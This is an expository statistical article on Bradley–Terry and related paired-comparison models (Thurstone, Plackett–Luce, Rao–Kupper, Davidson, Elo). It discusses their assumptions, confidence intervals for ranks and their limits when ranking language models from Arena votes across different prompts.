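# Bradley–Terry and other parametric ranking models: their statistical guarantees and their limits for comparing language models across prompts

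## Pairwise comparisons of language models and the ranking problem

A pairwise comparison is a judgement of which of two items is better. Psychologists have collected such judgements since the 1920s, and chess ratings use similar data, with each game treated as a comparison of two players. Pairwise comparisons have also become a common way to rank language models. People read two models' answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. The usual way to turn many of these votes into a ranking is to fit a Bradley–Terry model, in which each language model has a single fixed score and the chance that one beats another depends only on the difference between their scores.

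The best-known source of votes is Arena, a public website that began at UC Berkeley in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. A visitor types any prompt, and the site picks two language models and shows their answers side by side without names. The visitor can vote that the left answer is better, that the right one is better, that they tie, or that both are bad (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*). The names appear only after the vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes on anonymous answers count towards the official rankings. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, wrote in *$100M in eight months* that the site had gathered more than 82 million votes by June 2026.

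### What a vote records

For ranking, a vote consists of a prompt, a pair of language models and an outcome. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, describe such data with two separate probabilities: the probability that a given pair receives a vote on a given prompt (the selection probability), and the probability of each outcome once it does. Only the outcome probabilities show which language model people prefer. The selection probabilities determine how votes are distributed across pairs and prompts, and in practice the distribution is uneven.

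Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, count 135,634 judgements on 53 language models in the votes that Arena published for April to July 2025. An even spread over the 1,378 possible pairs would give each pair about 98 votes, but Arena does not aim for one. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, explain that the platform steers votes towards pairs of similar strength, where the outcome is most uncertain and another vote is most useful. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) notes that Arena also makes the spread more uneven by showing a new language model very often in the weeks after its launch, and often against its own predecessor.

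The prompts are also unevenly distributed, because visitors write whatever they like. Jung and colleagues classified about 30% of them as programming and software development. More than a thousand contain only a greeting, and 205 are questions about how many r's are in "strawberry".

In that dataset, 27.5% of the judgements have no winner, so fitting a statistical model of wins and losses requires a rule for handling them. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) drops the "both are bad" votes and counts a tie as half a win for each side.

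### Why people compare instead of grading

People's choices between two answers are often less noisy than the marks out of ten they would give each one, although marks carry more information and can be subtracted to give a comparison. Chiang and colleagues chose pairwise comparisons for Arena because they saw no way to hold a large crowd of strangers to one grading rubric.

There is direct evidence for asking people to compare items rather than score them. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) reports seven experiments in which paid online workers judged things like the area of a circle, the age of a person in a photograph and the pitch of a piano key. Some tasks asked for numbers and others for comparisons. Comparisons derived by subtracting workers' numbers were often noisier than comparisons that workers made directly. But a single comparison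 carries at most one bit of information, and in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) comparisons gave better final estimates only where their noise was low enough to make up for that.

Pairwise comparisons also seem more stable over time than absolute scores. Chen and colleagues studied 1,260,967 Arena votes, cast from May 2023 to August 2024, on pairs of language models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and they conclude that voters had become harder to please. An absolute score from 2023 would therefore have meant something different from the same score in 2024. Among votes that picked a winner, however, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024, when most of the votes were cast.

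It is less clear whether any of this applies to AI judges, which are language models that stand in for human voters. In *MENLO* (2025), which covers 47 languages, AI judges scored answers more reliably when they saw two side by side than when they saw one at a time. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) found no significant difference between the two formats.

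A pairwise comparison records which answer won, but not how good either answer was or how strong the preference was. Two excellent answers and two useless ones can produce the same record, a win for the left-hand answer. Jung and colleagues found that voters picked a winner in 79% of the cases where the prompt was a bare greeting, though the answers often barely differed. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports similar behavior in two AI judges. Their scores for the two answers differed by well under half a point out of ten on average, but they still named winners when forced to choose, and on many questions with nearly equal scores the winner changed from one run to the next. A few such votes provide very little information, but thousands can still be useful because a real difference in quality moves the win rate away from one half.

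### Scores, ranks and the comparison graph

A score, written θ (theta), is the unobserved number that a statistical model assigns to an item. On the log-odds scale, the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that the first item beats the second. A difference of 0 means an even contest, and a difference of 0.85 means odds of about 2.3 to 1, or a 70% chance of winning. Adding ten to every score changes no probability, so votes can't determine the zero point. Analysts set it by convention, for example by making the scores sum to zero.

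An item's rank follows from the scores by counting:

rank of item i = 1 + the number of items j with θⱼ > θᵢ

The best item has rank 1, and two items with equal scores share a rank. Chiang and colleagues define Arena's ranks this way.

Votes can support a ranking of all the items only if the comparison graph is connected. This graph has one node for each item and an edge between any two items that people have compared, and it is connected if a chain of compared pairs links any two items. Suppose that voters have compared A with B, and C with D, but never an item from the first pair with one from the second. We can estimate the gap between A and B and the gap between C and D from these votes. But adding the same amount to the scores of C and D leaves the probability of every observed outcome unchanged, so the votes fit equally well whether C and D stand above A and B, below them, or in between.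 The scores are therefore not identifiable, which means that no amount of data on these two pairs could determine them. For this reason, Shah and colleagues assume throughout their analysis that the graph is connected.

Votes between B and C would connect the two groups. The gap between A and D could then be estimated by adding up the gaps along the chain, even if nobody ever compares A with D. This is convenient for a platform with hundreds of language models, but it assumes that gaps do add up, and if only a handful of votes link the two groups, the gap between them remains poorly known. The graph is easy to connect using all of Arena's votes together, but this gets harder when an analyst keeps only the votes on, say, legal questions in Finnish, because many edges then disappear.

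### Three questions, one example

Suppose that voters compare three language models, A, B and C, with 100 votes on each pair and no ties. A beats B 52 times, A beats C 70 times and B beats C 68 times. (The numbers are invented.)

The Bradley–Terry model, with the scores summing to zero, gives about 0.31 for A, 0.22 for B and −0.53 for C. These are estimates of the true scores, which one would learn only from unlimited votes.

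Sorting the estimates gives the order A, B, C. Recovering the order can be much easier than estimating the scores, since C's estimate could be off by a wide margin without changing its place. It can also be much harder, as it is for A and B here.

We usually express the uncertainty in an estimate as a confidence interval, a range that a procedure computes from the data and that should contain the true value with a stated probability. The procedure's coverage is the probability that its intervals actually contain the true value. Coverage is a property of the procedure, not of any one interval. If we collected 300 new votes many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals should contain the true value. If only 80% did, the procedure would have poor coverage, even though its intervals were labeled 95%.

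In the example, the standard large-sample formula gives a 95% interval of −0.24 to 0.41 for A's lead over B. The interval includes zero, so the votes are not enough to tell which of the two is better. The intervals for the leads over C are 0.42 to 1.10 for B and 0.50 to 1.19 for A.

A ranking relies on all of these intervals being correct at once, and the probability of that is called simultaneous coverage. If each of three intervals has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 15%. With 53 such intervals and independent errors, the chance that all are right is about 7%. Achieving 95% simultaneous coverage requires wider intervals. Here, the widened intervals for A's and B's leads over C still lie above zero. The votes therefore support placing C third, but not the order of A and B that the list "A, B, C" implies.

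### Why ranks are harder to handle than scores

If four of the 300 votes change so that B beats A by 52 to 48, the estimated scores of A and B each move by only about 0.06, but their ranks swap. A small change in the data changes the scores slightly, but it can move a model's rank by a whole place, or by several places where many scores are close together.

Scores on a big leaderboard are usually close. Moondra and colleagues report that in early May 2026 only 50 points separated first place from fiftieth on Arena. A 400-point gap on Arena's scale corresponds to odds of ten to one, so the leader would win about 57% of its decisive votes against the fiftieth-place model.

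These jumps make standard tools fail. Intervals for scores usually rely on the central limit theorem, under which the errors of many estimates approach a bell curve as data accumulate. Chandra and Xie (2025), in *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets*, point out that the theorem does not apply to estimated ranks, which can only be whole numbers. The ordinary bootstrap, which measures uncertainty by redoing the calculation on random resamples of the data, also fails for ranks. Near-ties cause trouble, and the reason is clearest when two items have exactly the same true score, because their estimated order then remains close to a coin toss however many votes come in.

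Ranks depend only on the signs of the score differences, so an interval that misses the true size of a difference causes no ranking error unless it puts the wrong item ahead. In simulations, *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (2024) found bootstrap intervals that missed the true differences too often but still led to correct statements about rank.

Since November 2025, Arena's table has shown each model's raw rank, which is its position by estimated score, beside a "rank spread", the range of positions consistent with the confidence intervals for the scores.

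### Whether there is one ranking at all

A language model may have no single rank until we specify the prompts, although we have so far assumed that each has one true score and that the only obstacle to finding it is a shortage of votes. One language model may be better than another at code but worse at prose. Suppose that A wins 70% of the votes against B on code and 40% on everything else. If code makes up 30% of the prompts, B wins 51% of all votes; if it makes up 40%, A wins 52%. More votes on either mix of prompts would only confirm that mix's winner. Real rankings also change with the prompts. In the data that Jung and colleagues analysed, a language model called minimax-m1 stood 19th overall and first in mathematics, and three of Anthropic's Claude models were in the top five for data processing although none made the overall top twenty. Dividing prompts by broad subject does not always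 settle the ranking either. In *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026), none of five leading language models consistently beat another within a category.

Buyers choose products from public leaderboards, and a buyer who needs legal documents summarised gets little from a ranking based largely on programmers' prompts. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, add that the right statistical guarantee depends on the decision. Someone asking whether a particular language model belongs in the top five needs a guarantee about that model's rank, but a choice that depends on the order of several models requires simultaneous coverage of all their ranks.

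Routers are programs that send each prompt to one of many language models. Arena built one, called Max, from more than five million votes. An overall ranking is of little use to a router, which has to pick the best language model for each prompt, including prompts nobody has voted on.

Finally, developers submit unreleased versions of their models to Arena under codenames and use the votes to decide which to release. They often want to compare two versions of their own system, which are likely to have close scores, and the order is hardest to establish when scores are close.

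## The Bradley–Terry model and related models with one score per item

The Bradley–Terry model turns a table of wins and losses into one score per item. It is named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952, but Ernst Zermelo had already applied it to chess in 1929. His paper appeared in English in 2001 as *The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory*. Zermelo wrote that counting wins works well when everyone plays everyone else equally often, but "fails completely" when a tournament breaks off early and some players have played more games than others. Lester Ford derived the model again in 1957. According to Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928*, the researchers of the 1950s may not have known Zermelo's paper, since they did not cite it. In the Rasch model, used in educational testing, a person faces a test question instead of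 an opponent, and *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* points out that the two models are closely related.

### From strengths to scores

Each item i has a positive strength, πᵢ. The probability that i beats j is i's share of their combined strength:

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

The Bradley–Terry model works like a raffle in which each item holds as many tickets as it has strength. An item of strength 4 beats an item of strength 2 with probability 4/6, or 2/3. The odds of winning are the ratio of the strengths, here 2 to 1.

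An item's score is the natural logarithm of its strength, θᵢ = ln πᵢ. The log-odds that i beats j are then θᵢ − θⱼ, and the formula becomes

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, so any program for logistic regression can fit the model. Each vote becomes a row of data with 1 in the column of one item, −1 in the column of the other and 0 everywhere else.

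Doubling every strength adds 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to every score, so the odds don't change. Bradley and Terry fixed the scale by making the strengths add up to one. The usual convention today is to centre the scores so that they average zero.

Centring makes each score depend on which other items are in the list. For example, items with strengths 4, 2 and 1 have centred scores of 0.69, 0 and −0.69. Adding a fourth item with strength 0.5 raises the first item's centred score to 1.04, although its chances of beating the other two do not change. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) therefore calls the uncertainty of an individual score an ill-posed problem, and recommends working with differences or with centred scores.

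### Fitting the model to votes

Suppose that voters compare items A, B and C, with 30 comparisons per pair and these (invented) results:

| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 20 | 24 | 44 |
| B | 10 | – | 20 | 30 |
| C | 6 | 10 | – | 16 |

The likelihood is the probability of these outcomes for a given set of scores. If the votes are independent, it is a product over pairs. Writing wᵢⱼ for the number of times i beat j,

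L = product over all pairs of P(i beats j)^wᵢⱼ × P(j beats i)^wⱼᵢ

Now take logarithms and collect the terms. With Wᵢ for the total wins of item i and nᵢⱼ for the number of comparisons between i and j,

ln L = Σᵢ Wᵢθᵢ − Σ over pairs of nᵢⱼ ln(exp θᵢ + exp θⱼ)

The maximum likelihood estimate is the set of scores that makes this as large as possible. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each θᵢ is zero, which gives one equation per item:

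Wᵢ = Σⱼ nᵢⱼ P(i beats j)

The left side is the number of wins item i had, and the right side is its expected number of wins under the model. Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 solve the equations for our data. They give A an expected 30 × 4/6 = 20 wins against B and 30 × 4/5 = 24 against C, for a total equal to the observed 44. B's expected wins are 10 + 20 = 30, and C's are 6 + 10 = 16.

In this example the model also matches the results for every pair exactly, because the odds of 2 to 1 for A over B and 2 to 1 for B over C multiply to give the observed 4 to 1 for A over C. The equations guarantee only that the model matches each item's total wins. Suppose A had instead beaten B 24 times and C 20 times, and B had beaten C 24 times. The totals would still be 44, 30 and 16, so the estimated strengths would still be 4, 2 and 1, even though A would now have beaten B more often than it beat C, the weaker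 opponent.

Zermelo solved the equations by repeated substitution. Start with any positive strengths, compute

new πᵢ = Wᵢ / Σⱼ (nᵢⱼ / (πᵢ + πⱼ))

for every item, and repeat with the new values. Starting from equal strengths, and rescaling so that C has strength 1, the first pass gives 2.75, 1.88 and 1 for the three items. The second gives 3.50, 2.04 and 1, and the fourth gives 3.88, 2.01 and 1. Ford proved that the procedure converges, but it can be slow, and Glickman recommends the standard algorithm for logistic regression instead.

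When all pairs have the same number of comparisons, sorting items by their Bradley–Terry scores gives the same order as sorting them by wins. According to Glickman, Bühlmann and Huber showed in 1963 that Bradley–Terry is the only model with this property among those in which the winning probability depends on a difference of scores. The model improves on counting wins when the comparisons are uneven, as they are on Arena. If B meets A 90 times and C 10 times, B should win about 37% of its comparisons. If B meets A 10 times and C 90 times, it should win about 63%. The Bradley–Terry model takes the opponents into account, so B's estimated score should be about the same in both cases.

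### Checking whether one score per item is enough

A set of t items has t(t − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair could have its own winning probability. The Bradley–Terry model describes all these probabilities with t − 1 free parameters. With 50 items, it uses 49 parameters for 1,225 pairs, so it can easily be wrong about some pairs.

Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, describes a test that compares observed and expected wins for each pair. For the altered version of our data, in which A beats B 24 times, the test statistic is 8.1. If the model were correct, the statistic would exceed 3.8 only about one time in twenty, so we reject the model. In a real taste test with 372 judgements on four versions of a product, the statistic was 2.0 against a threshold of 6.0, and Bradley saw no reason to doubt the model. In Bradley's experience with food and consumer testing, the model usually fitted well.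 When it did not, one or more of the items often had a characteristic that the others lacked.

This test can miss disagreement between groups of voters because it uses only the combined votes. In a 1952 example from Bradley and Terry, two judges compared roast pork from pigs on three diets. The first diet won 1 of its 10 comparisons with one judge and 7 of 10 with the other. In the combined votes, the three diets won 8, 12 and 10 of their 20 comparisons each, and a test found no significant difference between them. A test of whether the judges shared scores gave a statistic of about 8.5, above the threshold, which was again 6.0. The diets seemed equally good only because the judges' preferences largely cancelled out.

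### When no finite scores exist

The equations have no finite solution if an item never loses. Suppose A had won all 60 of its comparisons. Its expected wins can equal 60 only if its probability of beating each opponent is exactly 1, which no finite score gives. Raising A's score always increases the likelihood, so a fitting program either keeps raising it or stops at an arbitrary large value.

Ford gave the condition that rules this out. However we split the items into two non-empty groups, each group must contain an item that has beaten an item in the other. This is stricter than requiring a connected comparison graph, which only needs some comparison between the two groups. If we draw an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison, Ford's condition means that we can get from any item to any other by following the arrows.

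The condition can fail even when every item has lost at least once. Bradley takes the taste-test data and imagines that products 2 and 3 had won every comparison with products 1 and 4. Each product would still have some losses, because 2 and 3 sometimes beat each other, as do 1 and 4. The votes would determine the ratio of strengths within each pair, but the estimated gap between the stronger pair and the weaker one would be infinite. The same can happen on a leaderboard when a new language model has few votes, or in a narrow category of prompts.

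One remedy is to start with a prior distribution, which describes what scores are plausible before we see any votes. Bradley describes a 1973 version by Davidson and Solomon that amounts to adding imaginary votes to the real ones. Suppose A is undefeated, B has beaten C 20 times out of 30, and we add one imaginary win in each direction for every pair. A's estimated strength is then about 24 times B's. If we add half a win instead, it is about 46 times B's, so although the votes put A first, the size of its lead comes mostly from the prior.

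### Thurstone's model: a normal curve instead of a logistic one

The psychologist Louis Thurstone had reached a similar model in 1927, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, by thinking about how people judge. Each item produces a sensation that varies from one occasion to the next, following a normal distribution around some mean. A person who compares two items reports which sensation was greater. In Thurstone's "Case V", all items have the same spread and all pairs have the same correlation. With a suitable choice of units,

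P(i beats j) = Φ(μᵢ − μⱼ)

where μᵢ is the mean for item i and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value.

Thurstone's model differs from Bradley–Terry only in the curve that converts a difference in scores into a probability. If A beats B and B beats C, each with probability 0.667, Thurstone's model predicts that A beats C with probability 0.806, and Bradley–Terry predicts 0.800. Even if we knew the first two probabilities exactly, we would need about 20,000 votes on A against C for that gap to reach two standard errors. Bradley found that the two models gave very similar results in practice, and preferred Bradley–Terry because it had more extensions.

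The models differ more for items that are far apart in strength. If A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, C should beat A in 1.2% of comparisons under Bradley–Terry and in 0.5% under Thurstone's model. A platform that mostly compares items of similar strength has few votes on such pairs, so its predictions for them depend heavily on the choice of model.

### Choosing from several items and ranking them

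R. Duncan Luce, a mathematical psychologist, extended the idea to choices among more than two items in *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959). Luce's choice axiom implies that the odds of choosing i over j do not depend on what else is on offer. As long as every item has some chance of being chosen, the items must then have strengths such that

P(choosing i from a set) = πᵢ / (sum of the strengths of all items in the set)

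When the set has only two items, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. If A, B and C have strengths of 4, 2 and 1, people choosing among all three pick them with probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7.

The best-known objection to the axiom concerns near-copies. Suppose we add an exact copy of A to the set. People who would have chosen A now presumably split between A and its copy, so each gets 2/7 of the choices. The odds of A over B, which were 2 to 1, become even, but the axiom requires them to stay the same. This is a realistic worry for language models because developers often release several similar versions, but it applies only when people choose among three or more answers at once.

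In 1975 Robin Plackett's *The Analysis of Permutations* applied the same formula to complete rankings. A judge picks the best item from the full set, then the best of those that remain, and so on. The order A, B, C therefore has probability 4/7 × 2/3 = 8/21, or 38%. This model, called Plackett–Luce, is useful when judges rank several answers to a prompt instead of comparing two. For any two items, it gives the same probabilities as Bradley–Terry. For example, the orders that put A ahead of B have a total probability of 2/3.

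Other ranking models do not agree in this way. Bradley describes a 1960 model by Pendergrass and Bradley that behaves as if the judge compared each pair separately and started again whenever the results formed a cycle. With the same strengths, it gives the order A, B, C a probability of 43% and puts A ahead of B 70% of the time. Scores from rankings therefore can't always replace scores from pairwise votes.

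A simpler approach is to break each ranking into pairs. Thurstone did this in *Rank Order as a Psychophysical Method* (1931), where a ranking of four items counts as six comparisons. But the six comparisons come from a single ranking and are not independent, so treating them as independent can overstate the information in the ranking.

### Ties and the order of presentation

The basic model has no room for ties. Rao and Kupper added them in 1967 by supposing that people can't tell two items apart when the difference they perceive is below some threshold. The model has one extra parameter, ν (nu), which is at least 1:

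P(i wins) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + νπⱼ)

Whatever probability remains after both items' chances of winning is the probability of a tie. Davidson's model, from 1970, also has one extra parameter, which in this case can be any positive number:

P(i wins) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ + ν√(πᵢπⱼ))

In both models, ties are most likely between items of equal strength. If each ν is set so that two equal items tie 20% of the time, the Rao–Kupper model predicts that A, with strength 4, wins 73% of the time against C, with strength 1, loses 14% and ties 13%. Davidson's model predicts that A wins two thirds of the time and that losses and ties each take a sixth. Davidson's model keeps the ratio of wins to losses at 4 to 1 whatever the value of ν, so dropping the ties leaves an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. Bradley considers the choice between the two a matter of intuitive appeal because their results are so similar.

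Chiang and colleagues used a simpler rule for Arena, counting each tie as half a win for each side. This can shrink the gaps between scores. If Davidson's model were correct in our example, A would get 75% of the points against C, which corresponds to odds of 3 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. On Arena's scale, the gap would be 191 points instead of 241. Zermelo suggested counting every decisive game twice and each draw as one win and one loss, which gives the same scores as the half-win rule. But Glickman warns that this doubles the apparent number of games, which makes the estimates look more precise than they are.

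A similar extension accounts for people favouring whichever item they see first, or for the advantage of playing white in chess, by multiplying the first item's strength by a constant. Many experiments instead show each pair equally often in both orders, which cancels the effect only approximately. Suppose that the true odds of A over C are 4 to 1 and that coming first doubles an item's odds. A then wins 8/9 of the comparisons in which it comes first and 2/3 of the others. The average is 78%, which corresponds to odds of 3.5 to 1.

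### Ties and correlations in Arena's votes

Ameli and colleagues tested these models on 1,374,996 Arena votes from before October 2024, covering 129 language models and 3,455 different pairs. About 20% of the votes were ties. The original Rao–Kupper and Davidson models use one tie parameter for all pairs. Ameli and colleagues found this too rigid, so they gave each pair its own. To avoid estimating thousands of unrelated parameters, they calculated each pair's parameter from one, ten or twenty numbers for each of its two language models.

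They also brought back the unequal spreads and correlations that Thurstone's Case V leaves out. In their version of Bradley–Terry, the log-odds that i beats j are

(μᵢ − μⱼ) / √sᵢⱼ

where sᵢⱼ is the variance of the difference between the two items' performances. If two language models tend to do well and badly together, sᵢⱼ is small, and even a small gap between their means can produce a lopsided record. The item with the higher mean is still the favourite in every pair.

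In all, Ameli and colleagues fitted 30 versions of the Bradley–Terry, Rao–Kupper and Davidson models. The table gives results for five of the Rao–Kupper versions. The errors are typical differences between the predicted and actual number of votes for a pair, with more weight on pairs that have more votes. For the held-out results, they fitted each version to a random 90% of the data and tested it on the rest.

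| Version of Rao–Kupper | Parameters | Tie error, fitted data | Tie error, held-out data | Overall error, held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 130 | 103.5 | 67.4 | 52.8 |
| 10 tie numbers per language model | 1,419 | 23.1 | 32.1 | 32.7 |
| 10 tie numbers, with correlations | 1,935 | 22.1 | 32.3 | 32.0 |
| 20 tie numbers per language model | 2,709 | 16.8 | 66.4 | 53.0 |
| 20 tie numbers, with correlations | 3,225 | 15.8 | 67.1 | 55.8 |

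The largest version cut the tie error by 85% on the data used for fitting, but was no better than the original on held-out data. It has almost as many parameters as there are pairs, and Ameli and colleagues attribute the failure to overfitting. The versions with ten tie numbers halved the tie error on held-out data, but this improvement depends on the measure. When the measure is the divergence between predicted and observed proportions, with every pair counted equally, the version with ten tie numbers and no correlations did about as well on held-out data as the original (0.0317 against 0.0316).

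The rankings from the 30 versions were very similar, especially near the top. Adding correlations changed the rankings more than varying the treatment of ties did, but it hardly improved the held-out predictions. With ten tie numbers, it reduced the overall error only from 32.7 to 32.0. These results therefore give no strong reason to prefer the rankings that include correlations.

### Elo ratings

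Arpad Elo, a physicist who chaired the rating committee of the United States Chess Federation, developed a way to update ratings as results come in, and described it in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present* (1978). Elo ratings use the Bradley–Terry formula on the same scale as Arena's scores, with 400 points for odds of 10 to 1. After each game, a player's rating changes as follows:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

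The result is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. The expected result is the winning probability according to the current ratings, and the constant K sets the step size. The term in brackets is also what a single game contributes to the derivative of the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood, so each update is a small step towards the maximum likelihood estimate, based only on the latest game.

This makes the result depend on the order of the games. Suppose A and B both start at 1500, K is 32, and each beats the other once. If A wins first, the ratings become 1516 and 1484. B then gains 17.5 points for beating a slightly higher-rated player, leaving A on 1498.5 and B on 1501.5. If B wins first, A finishes ahead. A Bradley–Terry fit to the same two games gives them equal scores. With a K of 4, the final gap would be less than a tenth of a point, but ratings would take much longer to move away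 from their starting values.

Giving more weight to recent games makes sense for chess players, whose ability changes, but much less sense for a fixed version of a language model. Old votes on that model are as informative as new ones unless the voters or their prompts have changed.

### A comparison of four ranking algorithms

Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking Unraveled*, compared Elo and Bradley–Terry with two other algorithms. One was Glicko, an extension of Elo that also tracks how uncertain each rating is and makes larger changes to uncertain ratings. The other imagines a walker who moves between items and usually goes to the winner of a randomly chosen comparison, and it ranks items by how often the walker visits them. (Some spectral methods for estimating Bradley–Terry scores use a similar random walk.)

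They used two datasets. The first had 244,978 Arena comparisons of 57 language models, with 954 to 30,416 comparisons per model. The second, from a tool called SLAM, had 2,858 comparisons of 11 language models and was nearly balanced, with 501 to 529 comparisons per model.

In one test, Daynauth and colleagues took every set of three language models in which A won most of its comparisons with B, and B won most of its comparisons with C. They counted how often the final ranking kept the order A, B, C. In the other test, they fitted each algorithm to 75% of the data and predicted how many times each model would beat each other model in the remaining 25%. They used an F1 score to compare the predicted and actual numbers of wins, which is 1 when the two match.

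| Algorithm | Order kept, Arena | Order kept, SLAM | F1, Arena | F1, SLAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 77.3% | 56.7% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Elo | 68.2% | 52.5% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Glicko | 56.5% | 53.3% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Random walk | 51.4% | 51.7% | 0.77 | 0.88 |

Bradley–Terry kept the most sets in order on both datasets, and on the balanced data all four algorithms predicted about equally well. Surprisingly, Elo predicted Arena's votes better than Bradley–Terry did. Daynauth and colleagues think Bradley–Terry overestimates language models that win most of their comparisons, such as GPT-4 Turbo, which had 12,288 wins and 3,979 losses.

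This explanation is hard to reconcile with the estimating equations. A maximum likelihood fit makes each item's expected wins equal its observed wins in the fitted data, even when the record is lopsided. If the fit overestimates GPT-4 Turbo's chances against some opponents, it must underestimate them against others. Elo also uses the same probability formula. Overfitting should be slight, because the model fits only 57 scores to more than 180,000 comparisons. The gap might instead come from the handling of ties or from the F1 measure, which is an unusual way to judge predicted probabilities. The result is therefore weak evidence against the Bradley–Terry model.

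The evidence that Elo is unstable is more convincing. Daynauth and colleagues tried 100 settings for each tunable algorithm, and Elo's F1 score varied the most. Elo's best K was below 32, the value often used in earlier work on language models. People sometimes try to remove the effect of game order by shuffling the games many times and combining the results. But on the SLAM data, two runs with 10,000 shuffles each still ranked two language models differently.

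Daynauth and colleagues advise against Elo for ranking language models. They recommend Bradley–Terry in most cases and Glicko for large, uneven datasets, where they worry that a new language model could rank too high after a few lucky wins. Glicko guards against this by tracking the uncertainty of each rating. That is not a reason to abandon Bradley–Terry, though, because a confidence interval can show how uncertain a score is when it is based on only a few votes.

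## What these models assume about preferences

Reading a Bradley–Terry score as a summary of people's preferences requires assuming that each item has one fixed score and that the logistic curve converts score differences into win probabilities. It also requires assuming that votes are independent, that the scores are the same for all judges, and that the order in which a judge sees the answers doesn't matter. Votes can violate any of these assumptions. Some violations distort only the gaps between scores or the widths of the uncertainty intervals, while others mean there is no single ranking to estimate.

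### One score and a known curve

If an item has one fixed score, its strength can't depend on the date, the prompt or the opponent. The date is easy to check: fit the model separately to votes from two different months and see whether the score differences agree within their margins of error. The same check works for two kinds of prompt. Checking the opponent takes at least three pairs, and relies on the fact that odds multiply along a chain in the Bradley–Terry model:

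odds of A over C = (odds of A over B) × (odds of B over C)

In the Bradley–Terry model, the rates at which A beats B and B beats C determine the rate at which A beats C, because score differences add up and each difference is the logarithm of the odds. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the odds are 1.5 and 2.33. Multiplying them gives A odds of 3.5 against C, so A must beat C 78% of the time. An ordering alone would require only that A beat C more than half the time.

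The rule can also fail because the curve is wrong, even if each item does have one score. Suppose that nine voters in ten follow the Bradley–Terry model and the tenth clicks at random. If those who follow it prefer A to B and B to C, each with odds of 9 to 1, A wins 86% of all votes against B, and B wins 86% against C. The rule then predicts that A wins 97% against C. The true figure is 94%, because the random clicks alone give C 5% of the votes, but the order of the items is still correct.

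### Weak, moderate and strong transitivity

Psychologists and economists have defined conditions that preserve an order among items without specifying a formula for the win probabilities. Each condition applies to any three items i, j and k where i beats j at least half the time and j beats k at least half the time. The last column shows what each condition implies for A against C in the example with 60% and 70%.

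| Condition | Requirement | A against C |
|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | P(i beats k) ≥ 1/2 | at least 50% |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | P(i beats k) ≥ the smaller of P(i beats j) and P(j beats k) | at least 60% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | P(i beats k) ≥ the larger of P(i beats j) and P(j beats k) | at least 70% |
| Bradley–Terry | odds multiply | exactly 78% |

The Bradley–Terry model satisfies the strong condition because i's score lead over k is the sum of i's lead over j and j's lead over k. Neither lead is negative, so the sum is at least as large as either. The same holds for Thurstone's model and any other model that applies an increasing function to score differences. The strong condition holds exactly when the items can be ordered so that a higher item does at least as well as a lower one against every opponent.

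Some preferences satisfy the strong condition but fit no scores at all, whatever the curve. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, give an example with four cars. Buyers always take the car with much better fuel economy, and otherwise they usually take the more comfortable one. Car 1 beats car 2 in 75% of comparisons, and car 3 beats car 4 in 62.5%, so car 1's lead over car 2 must be larger than car 3's lead over car 4:

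θ₁ − θ₂ > θ₃ − θ₄

Adding θ₂ − θ₃ to both sides gives θ₁ − θ₃ > θ₂ − θ₄, so car 1 should beat car 3 at least as often as car 2 beats car 4. But car 1 beats car 3 in 87.5% of comparisons, while car 2 beats car 4 every time because of its fuel economy. These buyers care about two qualities, and one number per car can't represent both.

### Testing for transitivity

Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, split preferences into a part that scores can explain and a cyclic part that they can't. Their main results concern outcomes with a size, such as winning margins, but the same arithmetic works for log-odds. In the altered votes above, with 30 votes per pair, A beat B 24 times, B beat C 24 times and A beat C 20 times. The log-odds are 1.39, 1.39 and 0.69. Scores of 0.69 for A, 0 for B and −0.69 for C explain leads of 0.69, 0.69 and 1.39. This leaves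 an extra 0.69 each for A over B, B over C and C over A, which is a cycle. The votes still satisfy weak transitivity, since A beats C two times in three, but they violate the moderate and strong conditions.

Singh and Davidov also prove that their tests can't detect a misfit when the comparison graph is a tree, meaning it has no closed loops. The graph is a tree when an evaluator compares each language model only with the same baseline. Scores then fit the results perfectly, whether or not the preferences are transitive.

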